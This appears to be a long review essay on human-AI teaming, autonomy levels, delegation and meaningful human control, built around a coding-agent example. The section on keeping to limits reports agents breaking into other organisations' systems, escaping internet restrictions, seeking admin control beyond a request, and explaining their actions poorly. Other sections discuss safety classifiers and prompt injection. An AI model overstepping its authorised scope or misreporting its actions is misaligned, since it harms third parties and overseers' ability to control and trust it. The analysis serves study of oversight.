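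*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, 2026) covers longer chains in which people and AI agents pass tasks to one another. In its framework, delegation includes choosing who does a task, transferring authority and responsibility to the recipient, and setting clear limits on what the recipient may do. The framework also calls for monitoring during the work, so that a task can be reassigned if circumstances change or the recipient fails.

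They also recommend breaking a job down until someone can check the result of each part. For the payment program, this would mean assigning "make this test pass" rather than "improve the billing system". They have not tested their proposed framework in experiments, and some work is hard to break into parts that can be checked. A programmer can check whether a test passes much more easily than whether the repaired program will be easy to maintain.

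Chains of agents also complicate adaptable allocation. If the programmer's agent passes part of the repair to a second agent, she may not know about the reassignment. She can keep her authority only if her agent passes on the limits she set along with the task.

### Who should have the last word

Many human factors researchers hold that the person should always have final authority over automation, including over who does what. Rouse argued in 1988 that this is difficult in practice, because people need help most when they are busiest, and somebody with enough time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without it. He concluded that the machine would sometimes have to start the reassignment.

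Experiments have supported both human-led and machine-led reassignment. Inagaki cites a 1991 experiment in which people managed resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves when to automate another task. In a 1994 experiment, machine-led changes worked better when workload could rise suddenly. In another study, tired people were less likely to turn on automation, even when they were supposed to use it. If only the person can turn it on, they may therefore fail to do so when it would be most useful.

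Letting a computer reassign tasks also has drawbacks. The computer can fail, so a careful operator has to monitor it as well as everything else. Its rules may also be too complicated to remember. If two situations look almost the same but only one of them triggers a change, the computer may respond in a way the operator didn't expect, which researchers call an automation surprise.

A machine that takes control because of bad information can be very dangerous. Madni and Madni describe the Lion Air crash of October 2018, in which the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic flight-control system, MCAS, received incorrect sensor readings and pushed the nose down more than two dozen times in 11 minutes. The pilots repeatedly pulled it back up but eventually lost control, and all 189 people on board died.

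One compromise is for people to decide in advance when the machine may take over. Some combat aircraft have a system that warns the pilot to pull up when it predicts a collision with the ground. If the pilot doesn't respond strongly enough, the system takes control and avoids the ground. The pilot doesn't have to attend to the handover but can know beforehand what will trigger it.

A rule that lets a coding agent give up control at any time but take more only with permission would stop the agent from extending its own authority. The agent could still do harm by handing over control late, because the person may not be ready.

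Inagaki studied an extreme case, an engine failure during take-off. Pilots are supposed to stop if the aircraft is below a critical speed, V1, and continue otherwise. They have only a second or two to recognise the alert, judge whether it is genuine, decide and begin to act. Inagaki's mathematical model accounts for false alerts, human misjudgement and the consequences of a wrong or late decision. In the model, it is better for the pilot to decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and for the computer to decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the situation.

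Inagaki also considered leaving the decision to the pilot but changing the display from "Engine failure" to a direct instruction to go or abort. In a later experiment with Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority moved between the pilot and the computer.

This calculation is possible because a take-off has two choices, a known deadline and consequences engineers can estimate. The programmer can set similar rules for narrow cases, such as letting the agent reverse its own change if payments start to fail. For most of the agent's other decisions, neither she nor its developer could calculate in advance who should have control.

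## Whether systems built on foundation models meet the threshold

A coding agent needs some autonomy before anyone can leave a decision to it. Tsamados and colleagues require a machine teammate to have more autonomy than traditional automation, and they state that systems built on foundation models "exhibit such autonomy".

They give no test for this, and other parts of their article seem to count against it. They observe that AI systems have become more dependent on people, who have to prompt them, check their outputs and give feedback for their training. They say people find it hard to share a mental model with these systems partly because the systems lack reasoning and planning. They also think the systems cannot recognise which tasks are beyond them.

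A system that depends on prompting can still be autonomous, because it can decide a great deal by itself once a person has started it. A programmer's coding agent, for example, does nothing until she describes a fault in a payment program, but it then chooses which files to read and what to change. An inability to plan would be a stronger objection to calling the agent autonomous, since it would soon need another instruction however much freedom she gave it.

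When the article appeared in 2024, most people used foundation models through chatbots such as ChatGPT, typing a request, reading the answer and trying again if it was wrong. Developers have since built agents on these models that routinely make and revise plans, so the article's remark about planning is no longer true in general. But people still start most of the work, and how well agents can detect when a task is beyond them remains in doubt.

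### The same model in four deployments

Suppose a company gives the same model to four programmers, each of whom has to stop a program from charging customers twice. The company sets different permissions for each programmer.

| Deployment | What happens | Level on the ten-level scale | O'Neill and colleagues' category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | The model describes several repairs or recommends one, and the programmer makes the change | 2–4 | No autonomy (a tool) |
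| Agent that asks first | The agent shows each change and makes it once the programmer approves | 5 | Partial autonomy |
| Agent that waits for a veto | The agent announces that it will install the repair in ten minutes, and does so unless the programmer stops it | 6 | Partial autonomy |
| Agent that reports afterwards | The agent installs the repair and sends a summary | 7 | High autonomy |

The model's knowledge of software is the same in the chat window as when it installs the repair itself. Yet only the last three deployments reach level 5, where O'Neill and colleagues begin to count a machine as a possible teammate. Whether a foundation model meets their threshold therefore depends on how it is deployed. This makes Tsamados and colleagues' sentence too broad, because it covers the chat window as well as the agents.

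Claude Code shows how a change of permissions can move a system along the scale. By default, it used to ask users to approve each action, which is level 5. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a new default for several subscription plans from August 2026, in which a separate classifier program checks each action, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend this arrangement to most of its Claude apps.

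For the user, this is close to level 7, even if the model is the same as before. The match isn't exact because, on the ten-level scale, only a person can approve or veto an action. The level can also change during a session, because the agent goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total.

The level depends on how the user behaves as well as on the agent's permissions. If a user approves everything without reading it, an agent set to level 5 operates nearly at level 7. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

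A controlled study for Anthropic gives better evidence. During a coding exercise, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to justify its new default. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own code.

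The model's behaviour also affects its level of autonomy. If a programmer tells an agent to ask before it acts and it acts without asking, it is working with more autonomy than she chose. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, so it depends on the model, the user and the design of the product.

### A "teammate" below the threshold

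Researchers also use the word "teammate" for systems that only offer suggestions. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) describes a field experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed ideas for new products. They worked either alone or in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist, with or without an AI assistant.

Experts rated solutions from pairs without AI 0.24 standard deviations higher than those from people who worked alone without AI. Compared with the same baseline, solutions from people who worked alone with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher, and those from pairs with AI 0.39. The AI also helped specialists propose ideas outside their own field, and people who used it reported more positive emotions. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI can provide some of the benefits of a human teammate.

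The AI was a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Participants asked it for ideas and decided what to submit, so it worked at levels 2 to 4, and O'Neill and colleagues would class it as a tool. In this study, "teammate" describes what the AI contributed to the work, which is a reasonable use of the word. But the results do not show how people would work with an agent that acts on its own.

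Some reviews also leave it unclear whether the AI in the studies they cover could act. Wang and colleagues included only studies of people working with "relatively autonomous agents" and meant to exclude those in which people merely used an AI-supported tool. But they also searched for studies of decision-support systems, many of which only give advice, so readers have to check each experiment themselves.

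### Levels based on the user's role

The ten-level scale came from work on undersea robots. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, defined by what the user does. It illustrates them with an imagined agent that a user asks to explain the economic impact of generative AI. The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level, and only the user's role changes.

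| Feng and colleagues' level | User's role | Who plans the work | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Direct everything; the agent acts on request or after approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan, divide the tasks and take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, after asking for the user's views | Pause the agent, comment and request changes |
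| 4 | Approver | The agent | Approve or refuse certain actions, and supply things such as passwords |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read a log and use an emergency off-switch |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these levels to rate the risks of agents and traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank. But the old and new scales differ on what counts as low autonomy. An agent that proposes each edit and waits for approval is at level 5 of the old scale, which just meets O'Neill and colleagues' threshold, but it could be at level 1, the lowest, on Feng and colleagues' scale.

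The work looks most like teamwork at level 2 of the autonomy scale, where the person and the agent communicate most and can take over tasks from each other. At higher levels, the user has less to contribute, and a user who only observes contributes nothing during the work. A range of autonomy therefore fits the idea of teaming better than a minimum with no upper limit.

The same level name can mean different things in different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user. The paper also notes that Morris and colleagues call their highest level "agent", meaning a fully autonomous AI, although most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

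Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without involving its user. They treat it as a design choice separate from the agent's capability and tools. An agent that can only use a calculator could run all day without supervision, while one with a browser and a code editor might ask for advice at every step. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly separates who approves an action from whether anyone can undo it. If a programmer approves a change that charges customers, the charges are no easier to reverse.

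Their proposed test for autonomy, which they call an assisted evaluation, fits this definition less well. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user helps a little more in each round until the agent reaches it. The amount of help the agent needs determines its level of autonomy.

Suppose the required success rate is 80%. The coding agent succeeds on 65% of tasks alone, 70% when a user approves its actions and 85% when the user also advises on its plans, so the test places it at level 3. The developer then installs a better model and changes nothing else. The agent now succeeds on 85% of tasks alone, so the test moves it to level 5, although nobody has changed how it is supposed to involve the user. The test usefully measures how much help an agent needs, but not how much latitude it has.

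### How much agents can do unaided

The best-known measure of competence is the time horizon developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which an agent is likely to succeed with a given reliability. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the agents' successes and failures.

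In a simple form of that curve, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and *h* is 12 hours, the agent has an 80% chance on tasks that take a person 3 hours. The programmer would probably care more about the 80% figure, since a colleague who fails half the time needs a lot of checking.

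*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the 50% horizon grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate is very uncertain (5 to 66 hours) because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate an upper limit.

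These figures describe how difficult the tasks are for people. A 12-hour figure does not mean that an agent worked for 12 hours or was allowed to. The figures also come from tasks that suit machines. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI can replace workers, partly because a program has to be able to mark every answer. METR acknowledged that none of the original tasks required dealing with other autonomous agents and that very few penalized mistakes. A time horizon is poor evidence of how an agent would do in a team, though it is good evidence of what the agent can do alone on a well-defined job.

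Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a major update that METR published in November 2026, added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models remained weaker on tasks that need judgement. When the models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

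In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes a similar gap in everyday work, arguing from data about work inside OpenAI and Google that agents there manage much shorter tasks than METR's trend would suggest. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than prominent forecasts implied. He largely leaves Anthropic out of the comparison because it has not released equally detailed data.

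So the coding agent is competent enough for many repairs, where a test can show whether the fault is gone. There is less reason to trust it to decide what the payment program should do.

### How much latitude people give them

A highly competent agent could still have very little latitude if people always supervised each step. In practice, experienced users of Claude Code often let it act without approval, though they also interrupt it more than new users do.

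A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest turns changed most, and the length that only one in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Anthropic points out that the increase was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. This suggests that people were giving the agent more autonomy, although they may also have been giving it larger jobs.

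People also seem to supervise difficult work less closely. Anthropic examined tool calls (individual actions such as running code or sending a message) made by agents that other companies had built on its models. It found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. A model classified the calls and tended to label them as having human involvement when they had none, so the true figures are probably lower. One likely reason for the difference is that complex tasks have too many steps for anyone to approve each one.

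The agent sometimes limits its own freedom to act by stopping to consult the user, and it does so more often on harder tasks. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to ask for approval. When people interrupted the agent, they most often wanted to correct it or supply technical information it lacked (32% of interruptions).

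These figures come from one company's products and mostly from programming, where results are unusually easy to test. They also don't measure whether the agent stopped at the right moments. But they show that many deployed agents, including agents that ask questions along the way, have more latitude than O'Neill and colleagues require.

### Whether they adapt and communicate

Summarizing earlier research, O'Neill and colleagues describe self-governance as covering adaptation and communication as well as decisions. METR's original tasks could not test how an agent communicates with a partner, because the agent worked alone.

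*τ²-Bench* (Barres et al., 2025) tests agents on tasks that neither the agent nor the user can finish alone. In its main setting, an agent works for a phone company and helps a customer whose service has stopped. The agent can look up and change the customer's account, but only the customer can restart the phone or change its settings. The agent has to work out what is wrong, explain what to do and respond to what the customer reports.

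Agents did considerably worse in this arrangement than when the researchers also let them control the phone. The synthetic pilot similarly flew well with simple software partners and much less well with people. But foundation models improved quickly. When the test appeared in June 2025, the best model solved less than half of the phone problems. Two months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 solved about 97%.

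A score that high shows that these systems can coordinate, but not that they coordinate well with people in general, because the customer in the test is another language model. That model describes the phone's state accurately and does what the agent asks, which a worried person with a broken phone may not do.

*Collaborative Gym* (2024), by Shao and colleagues, tested agents with both real and simulated people. Pairs planned trips, analysed tables of data or summarised research, and either side could act or send a message without waiting for a turn. People preferred the best collaborative agent's work to that of an agent working alone 86% of the time for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for research summaries.

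The agents did better with a human partner, even though they were often poor partners themselves. Shao and colleagues found that the agents often failed to communicate or to keep track of what was going on, for example by acting without telling the person. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. People also know things about their own holidays that no agent could find out alone, so the results partly reflect the value of that information.

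Adaptation can make teamwork harder. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents revise their plans as they work, so an understanding that a person and an agent reach at the start may soon be out of date. Updates, new tools and stored memories can also change how "the same" agent behaves from one job to the next. The programmer might agree on a small repair with the agent and find twenty minutes later that it had done something else, for good reasons. The paper offers an argument and a research programme, and does not measure how often such changes happen.

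### Whether they know their limits

An agent can hand over a task in time only if it can tell that it is likely to fail. In 2024, Tsamados and colleagues thought systems built on foundation models lacked this ability. Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested for the ability directly in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) by asking models to estimate their chance of success on tasks.

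Every model tested was overconfident about its chances of solving tasks, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Anthropic's tended to be. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. After failures, some models, but not all, made better decisions about which tasks to take on.

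The difference between the two abilities matters for handing over work. Suppose the coding agent estimates a 95% chance of success on repairs it will complete and 85% on repairs it will get wrong. If it were set to ask for help only when its estimate fell below 70%, it would never ask, and the programmer would get no warning. If she raised the cutoff to 90%, it would ask for help with exactly the repairs it would otherwise get wrong. If its estimates were the same for both kinds of repair, no cutoff could separate them.

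People can therefore correct for some overconfidence if they keep records of the agent's past performance. Records don't help when the estimates are nearly the same for good work and bad, and the models' ability to tell the two apart was limited. The rule for learning to defer also depends on how likely the person is to be right, which an agent can't estimate from its own limits alone.

Claude Code asks more questions on harder tasks, which fits the finding that models can predict to some extent when they may fail. Product features could also explain this pattern, such as a mode that requires the agent to present a plan before it starts. Anthropic did not check whether the questions came when the agent was about to go wrong, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a direct test.

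### Whether they choose goals

Lou and colleagues define the agency of newer AI systems as the capacity to choose and revise actions, ways of representing things and "even objectives". If these systems have that capacity, they do more than carry out a request.

This view has some support. Agents break a request into smaller goals that the user may never have thought of. People can also give agents a standing purpose instead of a single task. Anthropic rated some uses of its models as highly autonomous, including monitoring email for urgent messages and trading cryptocurrency for profit. If the programmer told her agent to keep the payment program working, it could notice the double charges and decide to fix them before she knew. The agent would then be very close to deciding for itself that the program needed attention.

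The opposing argument is that a person still chose the system's purpose. The trading agent selects trades, but a person decided that it should make money. Many of the changes that Lou and colleagues describe also start with people, as when a developer updates the model, rewrites its instructions or gives it new tools. An earlier review, *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025), described agents as active collaborators but noted that people can control the agents' tasks and objectives.

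The disagreement is partly about how large a goal has to be to count. Agents clearly choose intermediate goals, but the use data contain no example of an agent choosing its overall purpose. None of the five definitions of teaming requires this, so its absence does not disqualify foundation models. Intermediate goals can still matter as much as the original one. If an agent decides it has to get into another company's system to finish its task, the harm to that company is the same whether a person or the agent chose the task.

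### Whether they keep to limits

In 2026, agents entered other organisations' systems while working on tasks people had given them. During the summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, the Australian government and the United Nations later found that OpenAI's agents had used similar but less extensive methods on their websites. In September, another agent got past limits on its internet access, and OpenAI paused some work with its most capable models.

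Later that month, OpenAI dropped plans to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, gives two main reasons. The model was less reliable than its predecessor at explaining what it had done. It also had trouble with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", because it could continue without asking the user for permission and use outside services when that might be unsafe.

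The same model was better at complex work and less likely to stop before finishing a task. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and having it persist when a task gets hard. For example, if the coding agent can't repair the payment program without opening the customer records, it has to choose between opening them to finish the task and staying within its limits by asking the programmer.

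Anthropic describes a similar case within the company. Somebody asked Claude for permission to view billing information, and it tried to set up full administrative control instead, but the automated check stopped it. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety system had flagged as suspicious. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Such actions would be far rarer in ordinary sessions.

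These cases show that a highly capable agent can still be unreliable at keeping to limits. They do not establish how often agents in general exceed their limits. Several happened in tests or during training, and OpenAI did not release the model that fell short of its standard.

They also show an odd result of measuring self-governance by latitude. If an agent ignores an instruction to ask before acting, it moves from level 5 to level 7 or higher on the ten-level scale. It then counts as more autonomous and clears the threshold more easily, even though it has become a worse teammate.

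### Results for each kind of self-governance

On O'Neill and colleagues' measure, a system built on a foundation model is autonomous enough to be a teammate if it is deployed at level 5 or above. It would also need to do interdependent work and have a distinct role that people recognise. Tsamados and colleagues expect more of a teammate, including communication and commitment, and the evidence that today's agents reliably provide those is much weaker.

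| Kind of self-governance | Main evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude | Experienced Claude Code users let it act without approval in over 40% of sessions, according to Anthropic | Yes in many agent deployments; no in a chat window that only suggests |
| Competence | Lee gives a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for one 2026 model; results are weaker on tasks that need judgement | Yes for many well-defined software tasks; not in general |
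| Adaptation and communication | High scores with simulated customers in *τ²-Bench*; frequent communication failures with people in *Collaborative Gym* | Partly |
| Knowing one's limits | All models that Barkan and colleagues tested were overconfident, though most estimated better than chance | Partly, and not reliably |
| Goal choice | Agents choose intermediate goals and find tasks within a standing purpose | Only within purposes that people set; none of the definitions requires more |
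| Self-restraint | Agents exceeded their authorised scope in 2026, and OpenAI withheld a model partly for this reason | Not reliably |

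## Whether teaming keeps humans in control

If agents do not reliably keep to their limits, people need a way to control them. Tsamados and colleagues argue that teaming is a better basis for control than supervision alone. They define control as the decisions and actions people take to keep an AI system effective, safe, ethical and lawful while it is in use.

### The argument from supervision to teaming

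Their argument has six steps:

1. Supervision fails in four ways. Supervisors lose situation awareness, changes in the surroundings upset the planned division of tasks, people trust the system too much, and designers neglect legal and moral risks.
2. Foundation models make these failures worse.
3. Supervision offers only negative control, which corrects a system after something has gone wrong.
4. Systems built on foundation models also need positive control, in which people continuously shape what the system does by working with it.
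5. Teams that meet four requirements can provide positive control.
6. Control should therefore come from people and AI systems acting together, not from human supervision alone.

Somebody has to notice when a change in the surroundings makes the system unsuitable. One remedy is to specify in advance the conditions in which a system may work, as carmakers do for automated driving, and have a person take over outside them. Siebert and colleagues proposed adding moral conditions to the technical ones. Tsamados and colleagues doubt that anyone can list every relevant condition in a complex environment. For example, a company might let its coding agent change the payment program only at night, when few customers are buying, but overlook a sale in another time zone that brings in many customers during those hours.

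People also tend to trust a system more the longer it has worked well. They may then accept its output even when it contradicts their own experience, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

Tsamados and colleagues distinguish performance control, in which a person corrects or replaces a malfunctioning system, from what they call socio-legal control, in which a person recognises that a decision raises a legal or moral question the system can't settle. Suppose the coding agent finds that most double charges come from one country and stops them by refusing all payments from there. The repair works, but somebody has to ask whether the company may turn those customers away. Answering that question may mean stopping the program for a while, so the two kinds of control can conflict.

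Foundation models add to these difficulties because they process information too quickly for a person to follow. Their output also varies so much that a supervisor may not know what abnormal behaviour would look like. An interface that showed everything relevant would overwhelm the operator, while a simpler one might hide the problem.

People may also feel less responsible for what such systems do. Tsamados and colleagues cite research in which people's sense of control and the brain activity linked to monitoring an action's results both fell as automation increased. They expect foundation models to make this worse but concede that it is too early to tell.

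### Negative and positive control

The programmer exercises negative control when she reads the coding agent's report, finds a bad change and reverses it. This depends on somebody noticing the mistake. She can prevent mistakes through positive control, by agreeing with the agent on what counts as a double charge before it edits anything, and by adding a limit or answering a question during the work.

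Tsamados and colleagues are a little unfair to describe supervision as only negative control. Their list of the supervisor's five roles includes planning the task and teaching the computer, both of which shape the machine's behaviour before anything goes wrong. Supervisors also learn from one run and change the plan for the next. The difference is that a supervisor mostly shapes the work before and between runs, while a teammate would also shape it during a run. This matters more for an agent that makes hundreds of decisions in a single job than for an autopilot that holds a heading.

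### Four requirements for control through teaming

Tsamados and colleagues adapt their four requirements from research on cooperative AI by Dafoe and colleagues (2020). They don't specify how fully a team must meet each requirement, but researchers could test for all four.

**Shared representations**, also called shared mental models, help with control because people who know what to expect can tell when something is wrong. For example, the programmer and the agent should both take "double charge" to mean two charges for the same order, not two charges of the same amount. To test whether they share an understanding of the work, a researcher could pause it at random moments, ask each of them what the agent will do next, and compare their answers with what it does.

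The check would need repeating whenever the developer updates the model. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which an update could make an AI system more accurate but the team less successful, because people had learned when the old version made mistakes. Tsamados and colleagues think shared representations are the hardest requirement for foundation models to meet, partly because people can't easily interpret how these models represent the world.

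**Communication** includes reporting faults, attacks, intended actions and confidence levels, so that teammates can adjust what they expect of each other and how much authority each has. The agent might warn the programmer that a web page it read contained instructions to send customer data elsewhere. Researchers could plant such faults and attacks and measure how often and how quickly the agent reports them, and how often it raises false alarms.

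**Commitment** makes an agent's departures from a plan visible. If the agent has committed to changing three named files and then opens a fourth, the programmer has a reason to investigate. She can check whether it keeps its commitments by comparing its log with the plan. The check should include jobs that the agent can't finish within the plan, because easier jobs don't show whether it would keep to the plan when that means failing. Tsamados and colleagues want commitment only where changes of behaviour would do harm, because an agent that never departed from a plan could not adapt.

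**Conventions and norms** are habits and unspoken rules that a team develops by working together. The programmer and the agent might, for example, never change the live payment program on a Friday afternoon, when nobody will be there to notice a fault. Such habits make behaviour more familiar and shorten communication. Tsamados and colleagues also expect an established team to be less prone to over-trust.

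Researchers could test that expectation by giving new and established teams the same planted errors and comparing how many each catches. Anthropic's study of dangerous commands gives some reason to doubt it, because testers refused fewer of the commands the longer a session went on. Those testers were approving requests and had no chance to build up conventions over months, so the study doesn't refute the expectation, but it suggests that familiarity alone does not keep people alert.

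An agent could meet all four requirements by sharing the programmer's understanding, reporting everything, keeping to its plan and following the team's habits, and still give her no way to stop it. A team would also need directability, the requirement that members respond when others redirect them.

### Whether the argument holds

Even if supervision fails as badly as Tsamados and colleagues believe, teaming may fail too, for some of the same reasons. If an agent works too fast for a supervisor to follow, a human teammate will also struggle to influence its decisions as it makes them. She could slow the agent down to contribute, but she would lose some of the benefit of using it, and a supervisor could slow it down too.

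Tsamados and colleagues concede that research on teaming has mostly been about helping people and machines perform a task better, and that control is not central to it. They also report that the field lacks clear measures of whether a team's behaviour is legally and socially acceptable. They see this as a gap in the research, not a sign that teaming and control are incompatible. That may be right, but the gap leaves little direct evidence that teaming provides control, a claim they call a hypothesis. The hypothesis also assumes that developers will keep building on foundation models. If they turned to systems that are easier to explain and predict, supervision might become the main approach again.

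Teaming can also make negative control harder, because a person has fewer chances to stop an agent that has more freedom to act. Suppose the payment program handles 50 payments a minute and the agent installs a faulty repair without waiting for approval. If the programmer reads the agent's report 20 minutes later, the faulty program has already handled 1,000 payments. Good positive control would make such a fault less likely, but when one occurs, she can only limit the damage.

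Defenders of supervision could reply that organisations should first try supervising properly. The Patriot's operators lacked training standards and clear procedures, so their failures are not evidence against well-trained supervisors. Organisations can also restrict where a system works, and Tsamados and colleagues agree that a simpler system or setting produces fewer surprises. Better communication would help a supervisor as much as a teammate. Supervision also makes it clear who has to stop the machine. In a team whose roles keep changing, each member may expect another to act.

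A team can answer the last objection by having a human leader with the power to stop any other member. This is consistent with Tsamados and colleagues' conclusion, which rejects supervision only as the sole means of control. But teaming then adds to supervision rather than replacing it, because the leader still has to notice when to step in.

Neither approach works when people can't take part while the system is running. Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* describes such cases in military operations. An enemy may cut communications, a missile may arrive too fast for a person to respond, or there may be too many systems for the available staff. People then have to control the system beforehand, by limiting where, when and how it may act and deciding what should make it stop. A company can do the same with a coding agent that works overnight,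 for example by giving it no access to live payments.

Another approach reserves some decisions for people, whatever else the machine does. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, 2023), the human makes all the team's moral decisions. In one suggested pattern, "mixed control", the machine does the other work until the person detects a moral question and takes over. Van Diggelen criticises supervision for giving people the dull job of acting as a failsafe, but this pattern also requires someone to keep watching for moral questions. He also suggests that a machine could learn to recognise morally sensitive situations and leave the decision to a person, which would reduce the need to watch if the machine rarely missed one.

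### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where people often ask whether a human is in the loop (the weapon attacks only on command), on the loop (a person watches and can override it) or out of the loop. But an officer who has two seconds to approve each attack, and does not know how the system chose the target, is in the loop with only what diplomats call "nominal" control.

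Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful control in 2018. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people concerned. If the company has good reason to protect customer records, the coding agent's behaviour should reflect that reason and change with it. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

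Siebert and colleagues turned these conditions into four properties that designers can work on:

- **A moral operating domain.** People specify the situations in which the system should work, on moral as well as technical grounds, and the system stays within them. The agent may repair the billing code but may not decide which customers deserve a refund.
- **Compatible representations.** The person and the system have ideas about the task, its context and each other that fit together.
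- **Ability and authority that match responsibility.** Anyone responsible for an outcome has the power to affect it and the skill, information and time to use that power.
- **Links between the system's actions and people.** For each action, investigators can find the human decisions behind it, and the people who made those decisions knew that they were responsible.

They regard all four properties as necessary but not sufficient, and each comes in degrees. Only one of the four, compatible representations, clearly matches a requirement for teaming. So a team could coordinate very well without being under meaningful human control, for instance if the programmer had no authority to overrule the agent. People could also have a good deal of control over a system that isn't a teammate, if they had set strict limits for it beforehand.

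Boardman and McNeish offer a more practical way to detect nominal control, using six dimensions that a NATO team developed. These are how freely a person can choose, how much she can change the system's behaviour, how much time she has to do so, how well she understands the situation, how well she understands the system, and how well she can predict what it will do. The programmer who reads a summary and clicks "accept" does fairly well on the first three, because she may refuse and nobody is hurrying her. She does badly on the other three, so her power to refuse gives her less control than it seems to.

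### Who is responsible for a team's mistakes

If the repaired program charges customers twice, the company may blame the programmer because she approved the repair. Siebert and colleagues argue that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. If her manager gave her five minutes to check 2,000 lines of code, she had the authority to reject the repair but not the ability to judge it. Boardman and McNeish call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame for a system as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

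Tsamados and colleagues agree that people should bear less responsibility when a system reduces their ability to control it. But that responsibility has to go to somebody else, because robots, unlike people, have no legal personhood (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025). The manager who set the deadline, the company that chose the agent's permissions and the developer that built the agent may each have contributed, and each can blame the others. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

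The problem is harder when roles change, because the person who had a task in the morning may not have it in the afternoon. A team can reduce the confusion by recording each handover. Suppose the programmer lets the agent choose pricing rules for small orders, and it chooses badly. The record would show that she delegated the choice. Investigators could then ask whether delegating it was reasonable given what she knew about the agent, which is fairer than asking whether she should have caught the bad rule in a summary.

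### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Those people must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, according to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal.

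These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for many systems, but an amending law postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

US Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive does not use the phrase "meaningful human control".

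| | Article 14 of the EU AI Act | US Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | High-risk AI systems, but not purely military ones | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| What people must be able to do | Interpret, override and stop the system while it is in use | Exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force |
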